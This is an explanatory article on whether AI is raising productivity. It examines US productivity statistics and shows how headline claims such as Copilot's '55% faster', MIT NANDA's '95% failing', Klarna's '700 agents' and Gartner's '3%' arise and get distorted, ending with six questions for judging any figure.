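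Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes the whole pickup in US productivity growth to the labour market, according to Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of his report. Growth rose from 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022. During the pandemic many firms kept staff they did not need, which economists call labour hoarding. A firm that keeps 110 people to do the work of 100 has lower measured productivity. If demand then grows by 10% and the firm hires nobody, its output per person rises by 10% with no new technology.

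Luck supports this with three calculations. Slower labour growth accounts for the entire pickup, while investment in equipment slowed and the remainder that might reflect technology was slightly negative. After the San Francisco Fed's adjustment for how hard firms were working their staff and machines, total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Labour hoarding predicted which industries sped up, but none of six measures of AI use or exposure was a statistically significant predictor.

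The comparison across industries is good evidence for the hoarding explanation, since firms hoarded staff before they had LLMs. It is weaker evidence that AI did nothing, because a comparison of a limited number of industries could easily miss a modest effect.

Frey uses the same San Francisco series and reports growth of 0.2% for 2025, compared with a headline rate of 1.8%. The comparison is uneven because the 1.8% is the annualised rate for one quarter, and the matching full-year figure is 2.5%. Frey also describes the 0.2% as labour productivity, although he links to the bank's page on total factor productivity. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that total factor productivity did not drive the growth of 2024 and 2025, and that it fell in 2026.

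The same national figures cannot be evidence for both the dip and the harvest phase of a J-curve at once, though different industries may be at different stages. A defender of AI could attribute near-zero growth to the dip, when firms are busy with unrecorded preparation. That explanation conflicts with the idea that the economy is in the harvest phase, when measured productivity should be running ahead of true productivity.

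Carollo and colleagues argue that something other than generative AI must have started the pickup in productivity growth, because it began before firms had the technology. They do expect AI to have large and lasting effects. LLMs could still have contributed in the past two years, since an earlier cause may have faded as AI took over. Furman puts productivity growth at 2.1% a year since the end of 2019 and thinks AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points in total. Productivity rose by about 14% over that time, so AI would account for less than 4% of the rise.

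Workers' estimates of the time they save give a rough idea of how much AI could be adding to productivity growth. In surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the reported share of working hours saved by generative AI rose by about half a percentage point a year between late 2024 and mid-2026. If the workers were right and every saved hour went into output, AI would explain roughly a quarter of recent productivity growth. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some estimates assume people use all the saved time productively. If they used half of it, AI would contribute about a quarter of a percentage point a year, too little to pick out from the national figures. The true contribution could also be larger, because time savings don't include better work or work that nobody could do before.

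Governments have to act before economists settle the question. In the 1990s Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, judged that new technology would let the economy grow faster without inflation, and argued for low interest rates on that basis. Gulf Times reports that officials today mostly say it is too early to tell. Luck estimates that a change of 0.1 points in productivity growth moves federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years, and that borrowing could rise by $2.2 trillion, equivalent to about 0.7 points of growth, if the recent pickup fades. The 0.1 points that the CBO credits to AI therefore account for only a small part of the budget risk.

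Better data could narrow the dispute. The Census Bureau can ask firms detailed questions about AI in its Annual Business Survey, but it does not do so every year. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the answers from the 2023 survey, about use in 2020–2022, came out in autumn 2024. With yearly questions and quicker results, economists could check whether productivity grew faster in the industries that adopted LLMs first, though they would still have to allow for other differences between those industries and the rest.

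## How published claims and headline figures are made

Economists who study national data argue over fractions of a percentage point, but the figures managers see in press releases, advertisements and news stories are much larger and rarely come with a margin of error. Some of these figures began as careful measurements of something narrow.

### Who publishes figures and what they gain

Vendors publish productivity gains to help sell licences. A vendor can run ten trials and advertise only the best one without saying anything false. But vendors also hold usage data that outsiders can't get, so their studies are sometimes the only ones available.

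Companies that use AI have their own reasons to publish. A firm whose software does the work of hundreds of people looks efficient to investors, which helps if it is about to sell shares or has to explain job cuts. The managers who announce the result may also have chosen the tool. Firms seldom issue a press release about a tool that failed, so published cases overrepresent successes.

Consultancies benefit when clients believe that AI can be profitable but that most firms haven't yet worked out how to profit from it. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey report (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that the firms with the largest gains redesign their workflows around AI instead of adding it to existing ones. McKinsey sells help with this redesign. The advice may still be right, but firms that redesign their work probably differ from others in many ways that could also explain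 their gains. TechInformed, a technology publication, similarly objects that a 2026 survey by the research firm Gartner did not establish that successful firms' management practices caused their returns.

Critics also have something to gain, because stories about wasted money attract readers and some critics have a rival product or research programme to promote. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) opens with the word "Facepalm" and mocks the "blind faith" of executives.

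### From one exercise to all of programming

The 55% figure for GitHub Copilot comes from a trial by Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and asked them to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. They gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without.

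Change in time = (71 − 161) ÷ 161 = −56%

GitHub reported this result as "55% faster". Taken literally, that understates the gain, because someone who needs 44% of the time works about 2.3 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, or from 1.3 to 9 times as fast. Most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. Participants estimated an average gain of 35%, so on average they underestimated how much the tool helped.

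GitHub later advertised Copilot with the phrase "55% faster coding", without mentioning that the figure came from freelancers writing a web server. That task is short and self-contained, and the internet has many examples of such servers. The freelancers started from an empty file, had no colleagues to consult and did not have to maintain the code.

If a programmer writes code for three hours of an eight-hour day, and all of that code is like the exercise, Copilot would save 1.7 hours, or 21% of the day. If only half of it is, the saving would be about 10%. Cui, Demirer and colleagues analysed company trials that assigned access to Copilot by lottery. Developers who used it in their real jobs completed 26% more tasks, equivalent to about 21% less time per task.

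The Register generalised METR's early-2025 slowdown in the same way, with a headline that AI coding tools make developers slower. Reuters kept the qualification that the study had found this for some experienced developers. The freelancers' result and METR's can both be right, because the freelancers wrote something new and simple, whereas METR's developers changed large programs they knew very well. A company whose programmers do both kinds of work can't use either number as its forecast.

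### What the 95% counts

In *The GenAI Divide* (2025), Challapally, Pease and colleagues from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab, wrote that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 questionnaires from senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

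| Share of organisations that | General-purpose LLMs, such as ChatGPT | AI tools for a specific company task |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |

The headline comes from the 5% in the last row, which is a share of all the organisations, including the 80% that had never piloted a task-specific tool. Of those that had piloted one, a quarter succeeded (5 ÷ 20). Of those that had piloted general-purpose LLMs, four in five succeeded (40 ÷ 50).

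A task-specific tool counted as a success if users or executives credited it with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so the result depends on what people said in interviews. The researchers called the figures only directionally accurate. They looked for returns six months after a pilot, which is early for a tool that requires a company to reorganise its work. If the percentages describe the 52 organisations interviewed, 5% is about three of them, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 1% to 16%.

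The claim also changed as others repeated it. Fortune reported in an August 2025 headline that 95% of generative AI pilots were failing, although the researchers' table implies 75% for task-specific tools. TechSpot later reported that 95% of AI implementations did not increase profits. NANDA builds infrastructure for networks of agents, and the report recommends agents that remember and learn, so NANDA's researchers had a reason to stress the failures of existing tools.

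Most executives in the much larger survey by Yotzov and colleagues also reported no effect on sales per employee, so it is plausible that few firms had a visible financial return by mid-2025. But the 95% figure is a poor estimate of the share without one, and an even worse estimate of a new project's chance of failing.

### Klarna's 700 agents

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its customer service assistant, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In its first month the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as with human agents, came back with the same problem 25% less often, and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to raise profit by $40m that year.

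Klarna had counted chats and converted them into people. The press release didn't show the conversion, but anyone can check roughly what it implies. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month:

Agent time per chat = 700 × 160 × 60 minutes ÷ 2.3 million ≈ 2.9 minutes

At 11 minutes a chat, the same conversations would need about 2,600 agents. Klarna may have used the lower figure because agents handle several chats at once, or because the assistant took the easiest ones. Either reason would be sensible, but the headline still depends heavily on one unpublished assumption. Some customers might also have found the answer on a good help page if there had been no assistant, and in those cases the assistant replaced no agent.

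Klarna's satisfaction scores have a selection problem. If the assistant passes difficult cases to people, the human agents get the angriest customers and so receive lower ratings. The fall in repeat contacts is better evidence of quality, provided Klarna counted customers who gave up on the assistant and phoned instead.

In May 2025 chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost, which had lowered quality. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. It also kept using the assistant, although some critics took the change as proof that the assistant had failed. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60m. Klarna had listed its shares in New York two months earlier, so it still had a reason to impress investors. The assistant probably replaced a good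 deal of paid work, though less than a reader would infer from "700 agents" if some of the work left to people got harder.

### Why surveys of return disagree

In October 2026 several news sites reported that only 3% of organisations save money with AI. Gartner's original claim, given by Gibson (2026) in *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI*, was that 97% of organisations cannot achieve their desired cost savings through productivity alone. A firm that hoped to save $10m and saved $6m would be among Gartner's 97%, even though it saved money.

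Reporters dropped different parts of the sentence. The headline of Kelly (2026), *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point*, is that 3% of companies have recorded cost savings, which would wrongly put this firm among those with none. TechSpot wrote of firms exceeding their targets, and Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, wrote of firms reaching both productivity and savings goals. TechSpot's article keeps "through productivity alone" further down but leaves out "desired", which again suggests that the other 97% saved nothing that way. Kelly's and Moore's headlines leave out "alone", so people who read only the headlines can't tell that a firm might have reached its target by combining productivity with other means.

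Gibson gives no sample size for the 3%. Gartner also surveyed 297 heads of human resources in July, but asked them instead whether leaders agreed on where AI creates value. In the same month as the 3% figure, Gartner (2026) reported that 44% of chief executives struggle to demonstrate financial returns from AI to stakeholders. Some of those chief executives may have returns that they cannot show.

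Around the same time, Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise* reported that 81% of 3,500 senior leaders thought AI had made decisions and execution faster. In its press release, Deloitte's *Enterprise AI Enters an ROI Reckoning* (2026), the 81% of leaders became 81% of companies. The accounting firm PwC asked 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries about costs and revenue, and according to TechSpot 56% had seen no benefit to either. PwC's own breakdown is that 30% had higher revenue, 26% had lower costs and 12% had both:

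Share with at least one benefit = 30% + 26% − 12% = 44%

A journalist could truthfully cite 12%, 44% or 56% of chief executives from the same survey, depending on which result they chose to report.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, in Gibson | Reached desired cost savings through productivity alone | 3% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | At least 5% of operating profit came from AI, and its impact was "significant" | About 6% |
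| Tinkoff and colleagues | AI had some effect on operating profit | 37% |
| PwC | Lower costs, higher revenue or both | 44% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | AI raised their own productivity | 80% |
| Deloitte | AI made decisions and execution faster | 81% |

The share reporting a benefit rises as the question gets easier. Someone can feel more productive on the day a tool arrives, but crediting it with 5% of profit requires a large effect and some way of separating it from other influences on profit. Tinkoff and colleagues collected three of these answers in one survey, so differences between samples can't explain the gap between 6% and 80%.

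A success rate also depends on which firms are counted. Suppose that 80 of 100 firms use AI, 50 of those set a savings target and 3 meet their target. The success rate is 3% of all firms, about 4% of users and 6% of firms with a target, and a headline writer can pick any of these.

The choice of respondents also affects the answers. For an earlier edition of *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Deloitte surveyed leaders directly involved in their companies' AI projects, who were in part assessing their own work. Heads of human resources are further from the results, and Gartner (2025) reported that 88% of them had seen no significant business value from AI tools. In the same release, it reported that 62% of employees said AI had saved them time.

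Some surveys leave the meaning of success to the respondent. TechInformed notes that Gartner's public release in September 2026 did not define the smallest gain that counts as a positive return. In Canada, 88% of leaders told Deloitte (2026) they were confident they could measure their return on AI. In Deloitte's global survey, 71% tracked their total spending on running models, but only 44% tracked the cost per unit of use. The two surveys had different respondents, but a leader who doesn't know what each use costs will have trouble working out which uses are profitable.

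Finally, a survey may take place before a project has had time to pay off. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) describes large firms increasing their spending despite a payback period of five to six years. A project that costs $10m and brings in $1.8m a year, for example, has recovered only $3.6m after two years, so an executive surveyed then would correctly report no return yet. After eight years it has brought in $14.4m, a return of 44%. But if the tool has a useful life of only three years, the project loses $4.6m, and the early answer of no return remains correct.

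### Layoffs blamed on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

The count of layoffs attributed to AI relies on the reasons companies give. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic, or is losing customers, would rather tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Even when AI is the true reason, the company may be dismissing staff because it expects AI to replace them later, or to free money for computing. Such layoffs are not evidence of higher productivity.

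In a Gartner survey of organisations piloting or deploying autonomous technology, about 80% had cut staff, according to Digital Terminal's *Gartner Highlights Disconnect Between AI Savings and Business Value*. The rates were nearly equal whether the return was high, modest or negative, so staff cuts are a poor sign that AI works. Gartner (2026) concluded that such layoffs may create budget room but don't deliver returns.

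Companies' plans are also a weak guide. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce over the following year. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share reporting actual reductions was about half as large. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the people they dismissed and replaced with AI, but this cannot be checked yet.

The count can also be too low. Some companies may hide AI's part in job cuts to avoid bad publicity. The count also leaves out jobs that companies never advertise, and the British companies that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected to make most of their cuts that way. In March 2025 New York State added a box to its compulsory notice of mass layoffs for employers to tick if AI or automation was a cause. No employer ticked it in the first few months. This may be because companies are more candid on a legal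 form than in a press release, or because they are more cautious.

To check a company's claim that AI let it cut staff, a reader would want to know whether the company still does the same amount of work, whether the cuts fell on jobs the tool can do, and whether contractors now do that work. It also helps to know whether competitors that serve the same customers but use less AI cut staff at the same time.

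### When regulators step in

American regulators have acted against false statements about AI, mostly when a company could not support a specific claim. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The same year, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a combined $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI.

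Regulators have weaker grounds to act when a company quotes a true figure too broadly, as with the 55% figure. A closer precedent for productivity claims comes from the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertising. In 2025 it reviewed Microsoft's claim that up to 75% of Copilot users said they were more productive. It found that the study behind the claim measured perceived productivity, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or state its basis. Microsoft disagreed but said it would comply.

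### Six questions about any figure

Readers can judge most claims by asking a few questions, even if they know little about statistics. These questions can be asked, for example, about a 2025 Gartner release, which reported from a survey of 2,986 employees that those in "AI-relevant roles" save an average of 1.5 hours a day.

- Compared with what? Employees compared their work with what they imagined it would be without AI. Colleagues who did the same jobs without the tool, preferably chosen by lottery, would be a better comparison.
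- Measured how? Gartner asked people. In an eight-hour day, 1.5 hours is 19%, about six times the 3% that Danish chatbot users reported. The unit matters as well, since hours saved are neither output nor profit.
- By whom? Gartner sells advice, not the tools, so it has less reason than a vendor to exaggerate time savings. It is still worth asking whether the publisher would have released a disappointing result.
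- Over what period? The survey is from July 2025, and the tools have since improved a great deal. For a new tool the opposite problem is common, because a trial of a few weeks may end before people learn to use it or lose interest in it.
- For which users? The average covers only people in roles that suit AI. If they are half of a company's staff and the rest save nothing, the company-wide average is 45 minutes. Among all employees, 7% said AI had cost them time.
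- Net of which costs? The 1.5 hours includes no licence fees or training, and may leave out the time colleagues spend correcting mistakes. The saved time also has to go somewhere useful. In a 2026 Gartner survey of 1,865 employees, cited by Gibson, 21% of the time AI freed went into more innovative work. At that rate, 1.5 hours yields about 19 minutes of it a day, though an employer may also value some of the routine work that fills the rest.
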